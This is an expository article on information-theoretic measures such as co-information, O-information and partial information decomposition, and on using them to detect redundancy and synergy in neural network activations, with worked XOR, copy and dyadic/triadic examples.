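# Choosing among multivariate information measures to detect synergy inside neural networks

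## Information, redundancy and synergy in a network's activations

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate numbers called activations, which are spread across many small components. These activations carry information about things a researcher may care about, such as the class of an image or the next word of a text. Redundancy is information that several components each carry, so an observer can read it from any of them. Synergy is information that an observer can get only by looking at several components together. Unique information is information that one component carries and the others lack.

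Multivariate information measures describe how information is distributed across a network's activations from their statistics, without knowledge of its wiring. The main ones are co-information, total correlation, O-information and partial information decomposition (PID). All build on entropy and mutual information, two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

### Activations as random variables

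A trained network usually produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so the randomness needed to apply information theory comes from the choice of input. A researcher draws inputs from a dataset with equal probability, runs the network on each and records the activations. Every component then has a distribution of values over the dataset, and any group of components has a joint distribution.

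A *unit* is any component the researcher treats as one variable. It may be a single neuron, an attention head, an expert or a whole layer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that move information between positions in a text. Experts are parallel sub-networks among which some models route their input. The *sources* are the variables the researcher observes, usually units. The *target* is what the sources carry information about, which may be a label, the input or a later state of the network.

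Neuroscientists have long treated recorded responses to stimuli in this way, and some of their cautions also apply to artificial networks. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, point out that the result depends on the set of stimuli. An experimenter who tested human vision with far-infrared images would find next to no information in the visual system, and a neuron that separates French from German will seem uninformative on a corpus of English. A researcher may also reduce the long list of numbers an attention head outputs to one, such as its magnitude. Wibral and colleagues warn that a discarded aspect can carry information jointly with another even if it carries none alone, so testing it by itself will not reveal the loss.

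### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable X is the average number of bits that an observer gains by learning its value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A neuron that is active on half of the inputs and silent on the rest has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is active on only a quarter of the inputs, its entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. An observer can then guess its state more easily and so learns less from seeing it.

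*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains when X is known. If half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, the label has 1 bit of entropy. If a neuron is active on three quarters of the cat pictures and one quarter of the dog pictures, then in either state of the neuron one label has a probability of ¾ and the other ¼, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The neuron therefore carries only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the label, even though an observer who guesses from it will be right three times in four. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, never negative, and zero only if the two variables are independent.

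*Conditional mutual information* is what X adds for an observer who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Wibral and colleagues give an example with three visual neurons and four equally likely pictures. One picture is blank, one has a short bar that activates neurons 1 and 2, one has a short bar that activates neuron 3, and one has a long bar that activates all three. Identifying the picture takes 2 bits. Each neuron responds to two of the four pictures, so it halves the candidates and carries 1 bit. After an observer learns neuron 1's response, 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Neuron 2 always responds the same way as neuron 1, so it removes none of that uncertainty, and its conditional mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Neuron 3 removes all of it, giving 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The three neurons therefore provide 2 bits together rather than 3.

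Applying these definitions to a real network takes some care because activations are usually continuous. A deterministic network almost always maps different inputs to different activations, so the true mutual information between a hidden layer and the input or label is either infinite or a constant equal to the entropy of the inputs or labels. Neither value is useful. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, avoided this problem by training networks whose neurons could take only four or eight values. Other researchers add noise to the activations. Sorting continuous activations into bins afterwards is not equivalent to training with discrete values, because the network still computes with the finer values.

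### Three copies and the exclusive-or

Two small systems are the literature's standard examples of pure redundancy and pure synergy. Each has two source bits, X₁ and X₂, and a target bit, Y.

In the copy case, one toss of a fair coin sets all three variables, so X₁ = X₂ = Y. Either source alone determines the target, and the other then adds no information about it.

In the exclusive-or (XOR) case, X₁ and X₂ come from two separate tosses of a fair coin, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. If X₁ is 0, Y equals X₂, and if X₁ is 1, Y is the opposite of X₂. Either way, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given X₁ alone. So H(Y|X₁) is 1 bit, the same as H(Y), and X₁ carries no information about Y. The same is true of X₂, but X₁ and X₂ together determine Y.

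| Bits of information about Y | Three copies | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ alone | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, for an observer who already knows X₂ | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows show that knowing a second source can eliminate the information in X₁ or create it. Ehrlich and colleagues compare synergy to a ciphertext and its decryption key. The comparison is nearly exact, because the simplest unbreakable cipher, the one-time pad, XORs each message bit with a random key bit.

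Pairwise correlations cannot reveal the dependence in the XOR system, because any two of its three variables are independent even though together they determine the third. Searching groups of three would not be enough either, because XOR generalizes to parity, where Y records whether an odd number of n source bits are 1. Given any n − 1 of those sources, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical, since a layer of a thousand neurons has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples.

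### What inspection of single units can miss

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Its best-known early results came from studying one neuron at a time. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes why the field has moved towards other units of analysis.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a weighted sum of activations. A *circuit* is a part of the network's computational graph that produces a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea in this form. It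 studied small networks with fewer dimensions than features, which kept only the most important features when features were often present and stored extra ones when features were rare. Superposition would explain why a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models.

Ranking a layer's neurons by how much each one reveals about a label can miss synergy. If two neurons encode the label as an XOR pair, each scores zero, and a researcher may well conclude that the layer has lost the information. The same happens when attention heads, or features extracted from the activations, are inspected one at a time. Redundancy causes the opposite problem for ablation, the practice of disabling a unit to see what changes. If a second unit holds a copy of the information, the behaviour may survive,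 and as Barez and colleagues note, unchanged performance does not establish that the network did not use the removed information.

A linear probe on the whole layer is better suited to detecting synergy because it takes all the neurons as input, but how much it helps depends on the form of the synergy. Suppose one unit holds a random whole number between 0 and 99, and another holds the same number plus the label, which is 0 or 1. The first unit carries no information about the label, and the second carries only 0.01 bits, because it reveals the label only when its value is 0 or 100, which happens for one input in a hundred. Subtracting the first unit from the second recovers the label exactly, and subtraction is a weighted sum, so a linear probe will find it. The probe fails when the label is the XOR of two binary units, because no weighted sum with a cut-off gets more than three of the four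 cases right. Synergy is therefore distinct from non-linearity, and a successful linear probe does not show that any single neuron holds the information.

Probes and information measures describe what an outside observer could work out from the activations, but not whether later layers use that information. Determining that requires an intervention such as ablation.

### "Distributed" and "hidden"

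Interpretability researchers often call a representation distributed, a word that covers at least three arrangements. Two units and a label with four equally likely classes (2 bits of entropy) can illustrate them.

The information may be *repeated across units*, with each unit indicating the full class, so that losing one unit loses no information. It may be *split among units*. For example, one unit indicates whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle, and the other indicates whether the thing is large or small. Each unit then carries one bit, and losing either loses half of the information. Or the information may be *readable only jointly*. For example, one unit holds a number from 0 to 3 that is independent of the class, and the other holds the sum of that number and the class number, modulo 4. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they carry all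 2 bits, so losing either one loses all of the information. In a deterministic network, the independent number would have to come from some irrelevant part of the input, such as the background of the picture.

These three arrangements correspond roughly to redundancy, unique information and synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call them multiply local, singly local and de-localised. They also object, with some justification, that interpretability papers use "synergy" for three different things: interactions between attention heads, circuits spread over several layers, and superposition. For example, two neurons can each store one independent bit without superposition, yet the XOR of the bits can be read only from both neurons together.

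The split arrangement is the least settled of the three, because which parts of the information count as unique depends on the definition chosen. For example, a binary code can write sixteen labels into four neurons, with one digit in each. Under the version of PID that Ehrlich and colleagues use, part of that information counts as synergistic, even though the code seems to be a plain case of the split arrangement.

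Repetition protects against damage, while joint codes use more of the possible combinations of states but are fragile. Wibral and colleagues describe this trade-off for biological neurons, and Riedl and Rosas describe it for AI systems.

Information is *hidden* here if no single unit carries it but the units together do. The term does not imply intent to conceal. Whether information is hidden also depends on the choice of units. If two neurons encode a bit as their XOR, the bit is hidden from anyone who inspects the neurons one at a time, but not from someone who treats the whole layer as one unit. Later computation can make hidden information readable from a single unit. In another example from Wibral and colleagues, neurons 1 and 3 of the visual system above feed a small circuit that computes their XOR, and a neuron at the end of the circuit fires only when exactly one short bar is on the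 screen. In real networks, few units will carry exactly zero information, so hiddenness is mostly a matter of degree.

### A short history

The measures came from several fields over some sixty years. McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, introduced interaction information, now often called co-information, while seeking a way to measure association in tables of counts with many dimensions. Quastler had given the same definition in 1953 with the opposite sign, according to *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, and sign conventions still differ. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) takes a negative value to mean that redundancy outweighs synergy, while many other works take it to mean the reverse. Total correlation, which measures the overall dependence in a set of variables, also appears in McGill's work, but without a name; Watanabe discussed it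 in detail in 1960. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, criticized both measures. Total correlation combines all dependence into one quantity, and interaction information can be negative because it subtracts one of redundancy and synergy from the other. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) observes that researchers had come to treat redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive. Williams and Beer instead proposed PID, which gives each its own term, so that a system can have both. However, PID requires a target and an extra definition on which the field has not agreed, and the number of terms grows explosively with the number of sources. Partly for these reasons, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*,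 proposed O-information, a single number that needs no target and indicates whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a group of variables, and tried it on Baroque music scores.

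## Theory: co-information, total correlation and O-information

In three copies of a bit, and in the XOR triple, each variable has 1 bit of entropy, but the joint entropies differ. Any two copies have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and so do all three. Any two variables of the XOR triple have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and adding the third does not increase it. Co-information, total correlation (TC), dual total correlation (DTC) and O-information add and subtract these entropies to give one number for a whole group of units. None of them needs a target. A researcher can include a label among the variables, but the formulas treat it like any other variable.

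### Co-information

For three variables, co-information is

H(X₁) + H(X₂) + H(X₃) − H(X₁,X₂) − H(X₁,X₃) − H(X₂,X₃) + H(X₁,X₂,X₃)

For larger groups, the terms for subsets with an odd number of members likewise have a positive sign, and those for subsets with an even number have a negative sign. *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) identifies this alternating sum as a Möbius inversion, a standard way to isolate what a whole set contributes beyond its subsets.

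With three variables, the sum has a simpler form:

I(X₁;X₃) + I(X₂;X₃) − I(X₁,X₂;X₃)

Co-information is the information that X₁ and X₂ carry about X₃ separately, minus what they carry about it together. A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, because the separate amounts can add up to more than the joint amount only if X₁ and X₂ share some of the information. Three copies of a random bit give 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, and two independent random bits with their XOR give 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Most systems fall in between. In *Network information and connected correlations*, Schneidman, Still and colleagues computed the values for an AND gate with two random input bits. Each input carries 0.31 bits about the output and the two together carry 0.81, so the co-information is −0.19 bits.

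Co-information can be negative, so it is misleading to picture it as the area where three circles representing entropies overlap. Finn and Lizier (2019) make this point in *Generalised Measures of Multivariate Information Content*, where they call co-information "multivariate mutual information". Sign conventions also differ, and some authors reverse the sign only for odd numbers of variables. The safest way to identify a paper's convention is to check the value it gives for the XOR triple, which is −1 under the convention followed here.

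### Total correlation and dual total correlation

Total correlation is the sum of the single entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC = Σ H(Xⱼ) − H(X)

Here X stands for all n variables together. TC is zero only if all of them are independent. If the units are added one at a time, TC is the sum of the information that each new unit shares with those already added. With three copies, the second unit shares 1 bit with the first, and the third shares 1 bit with the first two, so TC is 2 bits. In the XOR triple, the second unit shares nothing with the first, and the third shares 1 bit with the pair, so TC is 1 bit.

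Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and removes whatever is private to a single unit:

DTC = H(X) − Σ H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ)

X₋ⱼ means all the variables except Xⱼ, so each term of the sum is a unit's private entropy, the entropy left in it when all the others are known. Subtracting the sum from the joint entropy leaves the randomness that at least two units share, which is why Rosas and colleagues prefer the name "binding entropy". In both example systems, any two variables determine the third, so there is no private entropy and DTC equals the joint entropy, which is 1 bit for the copies and 2 bits for the XOR triple.

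TC measures how much dependence a group has, but not what type. It is 1 for the XOR triple and also for a copied pair plus an unrelated third bit. DTC has the same limitation, since it is 2 for both the XOR triple and two separate copied pairs. But copying raises TC more than DTC, and XOR does the opposite, which suggests taking the difference.

### O-information

O-information is TC minus DTC. Substituting H(X) − H(X₋ⱼ) for each private entropy gives

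O-information = (n − 2) H(X) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

The value is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. James, Ellison and Crutchfield studied the same difference in 2011. Rosas and colleagues later named it O-information, short for "information about organisational structure", and worked out most of its properties.

Each bracket is the entropy of one unit minus the joint entropy of all the others. If the units are independent, the brackets add up to −(n − 2) H(X) and cancel the term in front. If the units are copies, one unit has as much entropy as all the others together, so every bracket is zero and only the positive term in front remains. Under parity, one unit has 1 bit of entropy and the others together have n − 1 bits, so the brackets are strongly negative. For four variables, the formula gives 2 × 3 + 4 × (1 − 3) = −2.

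When n is 3, the joint entropy has a weight of 1 and each X₋ⱼ is a pair. The formula then contains all the single entropies with a plus, all the pairs with a minus and the triple with a plus, which is exactly co-information. From four variables on, the two measures differ:

| System | Co-information | TC | DTC | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR triple | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
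| Four copies | +1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Four-variable parity | +1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

For four variables, co-information gives the purest redundancy and the purest synergy the same score. For the copies, every subset has an entropy of 1 bit, so the sum is 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1. For parity, it is 4 × 1 − 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 − 3 = 1. With n variables, copies always score +1, while parity scores −1 for odd n and +1 for even n. (Rosas and colleagues also report this alternation, but the exponent they print reverses the odd and even cases under their own definition.) The sign of co-information therefore has no fixed meaning beyond three variables.

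O-information keeps its sign because, as Rosas and colleagues prove, it is always a sum of three-way co-informations between blocks of variables. For four variables, it is the co-information of X₁, X₂ and the pair (X₃,X₄) plus the co-information of the pair (X₁,X₂), X₃ and X₄. Each term is −1 for parity and +1 for copies.

For n binary variables, O-information lies between 2 − n and n − 2, and only parity and copies reach these limits. Because the range depends on n, values for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. A moderate value also gives little information about smaller subsets. Among ten binary units, for example, O-information limits how strongly a given pair can depend on each other only when it is above +7 or below −7.

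### Which measures of this kind are possible

*Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation* (Rosas, Gutknecht and colleagues, 2024) covers every measure that is a weighted sum of subset entropies, does not depend on the order of the variables, and is zero when all the variables are independent. For n variables, every such measure is a weighted sum of the same n − 1 quantities. The first, u₁, is the average mutual information between two of the variables. The second, u₂, is the same average conditioned on one other variable, u₃ is conditioned on two others, and so on.

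In a system of four copies, u₁ is 1 bit and the other blocks are zero, because knowing any one copy leaves nothing for the others to share. Under four-variable parity only u₃ is non-zero, because two variables become dependent only when the observer knows both of the others. The measures weight the blocks as follows:

| Four variables | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DTC | 1 | 2 | 3 |
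| O-information | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Co-information | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The last row shows that co-information fails because it gives the same sign to the block that copies fill and the block that parity fills. With five variables, its weights are 1, −3, 3 and −1. Parity then has a negative score again, but the signs still alternate across the blocks, so a positive total could come from u₁ or u₃. The weights of O-information instead fall in equal steps from n − 2 to 2 − n. Beyond three variables, "redundancy" in O-information therefore means dependence that is visible when an observer knows few other units, and "synergy" means dependence that appears only when the observer knows many.

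Entropic conjugation reverses this order. It replaces the entropy of every subset with the entropy of all the remaining variables, minus the joint entropy, so u₁ becomes the last block, u₂ the second to last, and so on. Rosas and colleagues prove that it also exchanges redundancy and synergy in any decomposition that follows the rules of PID, whatever definition of redundancy it uses. Conjugation turns TC into DTC, reverses the sign of O-information, and leaves S-information, the sum of TC and DTC, unchanged. By this test, O-information gives redundancy and synergy equal and opposite weight, and S-information measures their overall strength. Co-information changes sign under conjugation if n is odd and stays the same if n is even.

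The established measures cover every possibility in the family for up to five variables. For three variables, every measure is a linear combination of S-information and O-information, and for four, co-information adds the only other independent direction. Beyond five variables, some directions have no named measure. S-information and O-information are the only balanced measures whose number of entropies grows in proportion to n. For 20 units, O-information needs 41 entropies, while co-information needs more than a million. However, the 41 still include the joint entropy of all 20 units, which is hard to estimate from limited data.

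As a demonstration, Rosas and colleagues simulated groups of eight magnetic spins whose couplings were weak, favoured alignment, or favoured opposition but could not all be satisfied at once. Two quantities, one resembling S-information and the other O-information, accounted for almost all the variation in the building blocks. In the published version, Rosas De Andraca, Gutknecht and colleagues (2025) report that O-information also emerges as a natural axis of variation in real-world data. The proofs are general, but the spin result depends on systems chosen to differ in just these respects, and a neural network's activations may well vary along other directions.

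In *The many faces of multivariate information*, Varley (2026) arranges some of the same measures in a series, S-information minus k times TC. Setting k to 0 gives S-information, 1 gives DTC, and 2 gives O-information with its sign reversed. Varley concludes that DTC minus TC would have been the more natural definition of O-information, so papers with the opposite sign may appear. Varley also conjectures that k sets an order of interaction, with a positive value meaning that interactions among more than k variables dominate. (The paper's abstract states this backwards.) This interpretation works for parity-like dependence, which disappears if any variable is removed, but is harder to apply to copies. Three copies give +1 at k = 1 and −1 at k = 2, which would place their order between one and two, although every dependence involves at least two variables.

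### Cancellation

O-information is additive over independent parts of a system. Suppose a layer has six binary neurons in two independent groups: three copies of one another and three that form an XOR triple. The copies contribute +1 and the XOR triple −1, so the layer's O-information is 0. Six independent neurons also have an O-information of 0, as do three separate copied pairs.

TC and DTC resolve only part of this ambiguity. Both are 0 for the independent neurons, but both are 3 for the layer with the copy and XOR triples and for the three copied pairs. To separate these last two cases, a researcher has to look at smaller groups. Of the 20 possible triples in the copy and XOR layer, one has an O-information of +1, one has −1 and the other 18 have 0. In the layer of copied pairs, all 20 have 0. In a large layer cancellation will usually be partial, and a positive O-information then shows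 only that redundancy is larger than synergy. A few neurons may still jointly encode something that no single one reveals.

Co-information is a worse measure because it is zero for any group that splits into two independent parts. Adding one unrelated neuron to an XOR triple changes the group's co-information from −1 to 0 but leaves its O-information at −1.

### The dyadic and triadic distributions

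Searching smaller groups no longer helps if the same units contain both the copied bits and the XOR bits. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) constructs two distributions that show how serious this problem is. Each has three units, X, Y and Z, and each unit holds two bits, so it takes one of four values.

In the *dyadic* distribution, all dependence is between pairs. X and Y share one bit, Y and Z share another, and Z and X share a third. In the *triadic* distribution, all three units share one bit, and their other bits form an XOR triple. This is the earlier six-neuron layer with two neurons grouped into each unit.

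In both distributions, each unit has an entropy of 2 bits. Any two units have a joint entropy of 3 bits, because in the dyadic case they have one bit in common, and in the triadic case they share the copied bit while their XOR bits are independent. All three units together also have a joint entropy of 3 bits. Every subset of units therefore has the same entropy in both distributions, so both have a co-information of 6 − 9 + 3 = 0, a TC of 3, a DTC of 3 and an O-information of 0. No other formula that uses only these entropies can distinguish the two distributions, and this applies to the whole family that entropic conjugation describes.

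James and Crutchfield tried more than two dozen measures, and only five gave different results for the two distributions. One was the Gács–Körner common information, which is the entropy of the largest variable an observer could work out from any one unit alone. It is 1 bit for the triadic distribution, because of the copied bit, and 0 for the dyadic. Another was PID, which gives only unique information for the dyadic distribution, and redundancy and synergy for the triadic. Several standard algorithms for learning causal graphs from data found no links between the units of either distribution.

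This artificial example could arise in an ordinary experiment. James and Crutchfield imagine an experimenter with three probes in a piece of brain tissue, each touching two neurons and recording their combined state. A researcher who treats each attention head or block of neurons as one unit faces a similar problem. In this example, recording the six bits separately would solve it, because comparing pairs of bits would show which are copies. But in a real network, nobody knows in advance how to divide a unit's values into meaningful parts.

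The ambiguity also exists in larger groups. James and Crutchfield describe a four-variable distribution called "dyadic camouflage". When combined with an independent four-variable parity, it has the same entropies as a system in which each pair of units simply shares one bit. No entropy-based measure can then detect the synergy that involves all four units.

### Connected information

Connected information, which Schneidman and colleagues introduced, does separate the two distributions. It measures how much of a group's dependence an observer could infer from small subsets. Suppose the observer knows only how often each combination of values occurs within every subset of k units. Many joint distributions of the whole group will usually match those frequencies. The observer picks the one with the highest entropy, which has no structure beyond what the frequencies require. The connected information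 of order k is how much this maximum entropy falls when the observer moves from subsets of k − 1 units to subsets of k. It is never negative, and over all orders it adds up to TC.

For three copies, the maximum entropy is 3 bits if the observer knows only the distribution of each unit, and 1 bit if the observer also knows the distribution of each pair. All 2 bits of dependence are therefore of order two. In the XOR triple, the units in each pair are independent, so the maximum stays at 3 bits when the observer learns the pair distributions. It falls to 2 bits only when the observer learns the joint distribution of all three units, so the single bit of dependence is of order three.

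| Bits | Dyadic | Triadic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, single units known | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum entropy, pairs known | 3 | 4 |
| Actual joint entropy | 3 | 3 |
| Connected information of order two | 3 | 2 |
| Connected information of order three | 0 | 1 |

In the triadic case, the observer can detect the copied bit from the pairs but not the XOR, and so allows for one copied bit and three independent bits, or 4 bits in all. Connected information can reflect this difference because it depends on which values occur together, while the entropies depend only on how evenly the probabilities are spread.

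The drawback is having to find the maximum-entropy distributions. For single units the solution is the product of their probabilities, but for pairs and larger subsets there is generally no formula, and the fit needs one parameter for every combination of values in every subset. For binary variables, an alternative called model-free interactions needs no fitting. Jansma's analysis of this existing measure shows that it applies the alternating sum behind co-information to the log-probabilities of individual states rather than to entropies, and that it also distinguishes the dyadic and triadic distributions. With plentiful data, the computation needed for all the interactions of a given order grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

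Order differs from the balance of redundancy and synergy. Three copies and two separate copied pairs both have 2 bits of connected information at order two and none above it, but O-information is +1 for the copies and 0 for the pairs. The AND gate has negative co-information, and so net synergy, but no connected information of order three, because the joint frequencies of each pair of variables already determine the whole distribution.

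Normally distributed variables are an even clearer case. Their joint distribution depends only on their means and pairwise correlations, so all connected information above order two is zero, yet their O-information can be negative. If three such variables all have correlations of −0.3 with each other, any two share 0.07 bits. Conditioning on the third raises this to 0.15 bits, so O-information is −0.08 bits. With correlations of +0.3, conditioning lowers the shared information from 0.07 to 0.04 bits, and O-information is +0.03 bits. *Synergistic Motifs in linear Gaussian systems* (2025) proves that "antibalanced" correlation patterns always make synergy dominate in such systems. With three variables, a pattern is antibalanced if the product of the three correlations is negative.

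Interactions among many variables tend to make O-information negative. Rosas and colleagues gave groups of five spins random couplings. O-information was usually close to zero when the couplings joined only pairs, and it fell as they added couplings among larger subsets. But this is a tendency across random systems, and a negative value for a particular group of neurons is not evidence of a three-way interaction.

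Connected information also does not identify the mechanism that produced the data. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, reviews several ways in which pairwise mechanisms can produce dependence of order three or more, for instance when a variable that influences several others is unobserved. Schneidman and colleagues give an example with three observed bits and one hidden bit. If the hidden bit is 0, the observed bits form an AND gate, and if it is 1, they tend to agree in pairs. Neither arrangement has a third-order term, but the mixture can have one. Recording only some of a layer's neurons may produce the same effect.

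### Versions that single out a target

Researchers often want to know what a group of units reveals about a specific target, such as a label. The redundancy–synergy index is one established measure for this. It sums the information that each source alone carries about the target, then subtracts the information that all the sources carry together. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) proves that this index equals O-information when there are two sources and a target, and that the two generally differ in larger groups. For example, when the target is the parity of three sources, the index is −1 but O-information is −2.

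Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information*, took a different route. They calculated how much the O-information of a group of sources changes when the target Y joins it. Rearranged, their formula is

I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ)

Each term in the sum is the information about the target that an observer would lose if one source were removed. If the sources are copies, removing one loses no information, so the measure equals the full joint information. If the target is the parity of three source bits, removing any source loses the whole bit, so the measure equals 1 − 3 = −2. The measure excludes any dependence that exists only among the sources. Its positive and negative values are on different scales. For a binary target and n sources, it cannot exceed +1 but can fall to 1 − n.

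*Dynamic O-information* applies this idea to variables that change over time. The target is the next state of one variable, and the sources are the present states of others. Stramaglia and colleagues also condition every term on the target's own past, so that information the target already had does not count as coming from the sources. With two sources, X₁ and X₂, this gives

I(X₁;Y|past) + I(X₂;Y|past) − I(X₁,X₂;Y|past)

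If Y is the XOR of two fresh random bits from the previous time step, the result is −1. Ordinary O-information on the simultaneous states of the three variables would be 0, because those states are independent. The measure is always zero for a single source, so it leaves out information that a source provides by itself. A network that processes each input once, without feedback, has no past to condition on, so a researcher can use the unconditioned formula with a label or a later unit as the target.

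Stramaglia and colleagues tested the measure on four simulated bits. The next state of one bit depended on the other three jointly and, to an adjustable degree, on the XOR of two of them. Without the XOR influence, only the three sources together had a negative value. As the influence grew, the XOR pair also became negative, but the triple was more negative still, because the measure adds up contributions from all the subsets inside a group. A strongly negative value for a large group may therefore come from a small part of it.

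They then applied it to recordings from 169 channels in a macaque's brain, made while the animal judged the direction of moving dots. Earlier work had sorted the neurons by how much information each carried about the animal's decision, and one class carried none at any time. Individually, neurons in this class also had a negligible influence on the neurons that encoded the decision early. But when Stramaglia and colleagues searched for the groups with the most synergistic influence on those early neurons, this class became more important than the others as the groups grew, a contribution that inspecting one neuron at a time would have missed. The evidence is firmer for small groups than for large ones, because for the one target neuron they tested in detail, adding a sixth source gave no more synergy than chance could explain.

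## Theory: partial information decomposition and its rival definitions

Partial information decomposition (PID) avoids the cancellation in co-information and O-information by giving redundancy and synergy separate values. It divides the information that a set of sources carries about a target into parts called *atoms*. Shannon's quantities limit the sizes of the atoms but don't determine them, so a PID needs a further definition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 proposals, some of which give completely different results for a system of two coin tosses.

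### Three equations and four unknowns

Two sources, X₁ and X₂, give four atoms for a target Y: the redundancy R, the unique information U₁ and U₂, and the synergy S. The atoms have to add up to the mutual informations:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

A researcher can calculate the left-hand sides from the joint distribution. That leaves three equations in four unknowns, so defining any one atom determines the other three. Most proposals start by defining redundancy with a *redundancy function*.

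Adding the equations for the single sources and subtracting the one for the pair shows that co-information equals redundancy minus synergy, R − S. Subtracting the equation for X₂ from the one for the pair shows that the conditional mutual information I(X₁;Y|X₂) equals U₁ + S, so it equals the unique information of X₁ only when synergy is zero. In the XOR system, it is 1 bit, all of it synergy.

If atoms cannot be negative, the equations sometimes determine all of them. In the XOR system, each source alone carries no information about the target, so R, U₁ and U₂ are zero and the synergy is 1 bit. When both sources and the target are copies of the same random bit, the only solution is 1 bit of redundancy. For an AND gate with random inputs, the equations have many solutions. Each input alone carries 0.31 bits about the output, so the redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, and the synergy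 is always 0.19 bits larger than the redundancy.

### More than two sources

With three sources, a single source can duplicate information that the other two carry only jointly. Griffith and Koch (2012) show this in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* with an example in which X₃ is the XOR of X₁ and X₂, and the target is a copy of X₃. An observer can read the target from X₃ alone or from X₁ and X₂ together, but not from X₁ or X₂ separately.

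In general, an atom is the information that certain groups of sources carry and the remaining groups lack. All the sources together must carry it, and adding a source to a group can never take it away. For three sources, 18 patterns meet these conditions:

| Where an observer can find the information | Number of atoms |
|---|---|
| In each of the three sources alone | 1 |
| In each of two sources alone, but not in the third | 3 |
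| In one source alone, and in the other two together | 3 |
| In one source alone, and nowhere else without it | 3 |
| In any two sources together, but in none alone | 1 |
| In two of the three pairs, but in no source alone | 3 |
| In one pair only | 3 |
| Only in all three sources together | 1 |

A redundancy function I∩ takes a list α of groups and returns the information that every group on the list carries. This total can include information that is available even more widely. The redundancy of X₁ and X₂, for example, includes whatever X₃ also carries. Williams and Beer therefore arranged the lists in a lattice, with the most widely available information at the bottom, and obtained each atom Π by subtraction:

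Π(α) = I∩(α) − Σ Π(β), summed over all β below α

This is a Möbius inversion, like the one behind co-information. It starts at the bottom, where the atom equals the redundancy of all the single sources, and moves up, subtracting the lower atoms from each redundancy. In the example with X₃, the single sources share no information, because X₁ and X₂ alone are uninformative. The list containing X₃ and the pair (X₁,X₂) has a redundancy of 1 bit. The atoms below it are all zero, so its atom is also 1 bit. Higher lists such as X₃ alone also have a redundancy of 1 bit, but their atoms are zero after the subtraction.

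The decomposition has 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that these counts are the Dedekind numbers, a fast-growing sequence from combinatorics, minus two. The number of mutual informations that constrain the atoms grows much more slowly, from 3 for two sources to 7, 15 and 31 for three, four and five. With five sources, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the redundancy function, and few researchers would know how to interpret 7,579 values.

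### Redundancy as a minimum: Imin and MMI

Williams and Beer's own redundancy function, *Imin*, goes through the values of the target one at a time. The specific information that a source carries about the value y is

I(Xᵢ;Y=y) = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)]

summed over the states x of the source. Averaged over all y, it gives the ordinary mutual information. Imin takes the smallest specific information among the sources for each y, and then averages:

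Imin = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y=y)

It measures how much information an observer is guaranteed to have about each value of the target, whichever source is available.

*Minimum mutual information* (MMI), which Barrett introduced for normally distributed variables, takes the minimum only once, after averaging:

MMI = minᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y)

Under MMI, the weaker of two sources never has any unique information, and the synergy is the joint information minus the larger of the amounts the two sources provide individually. MMI synergy therefore measures how much more an observer learns about the target from both sources than from the better one alone.

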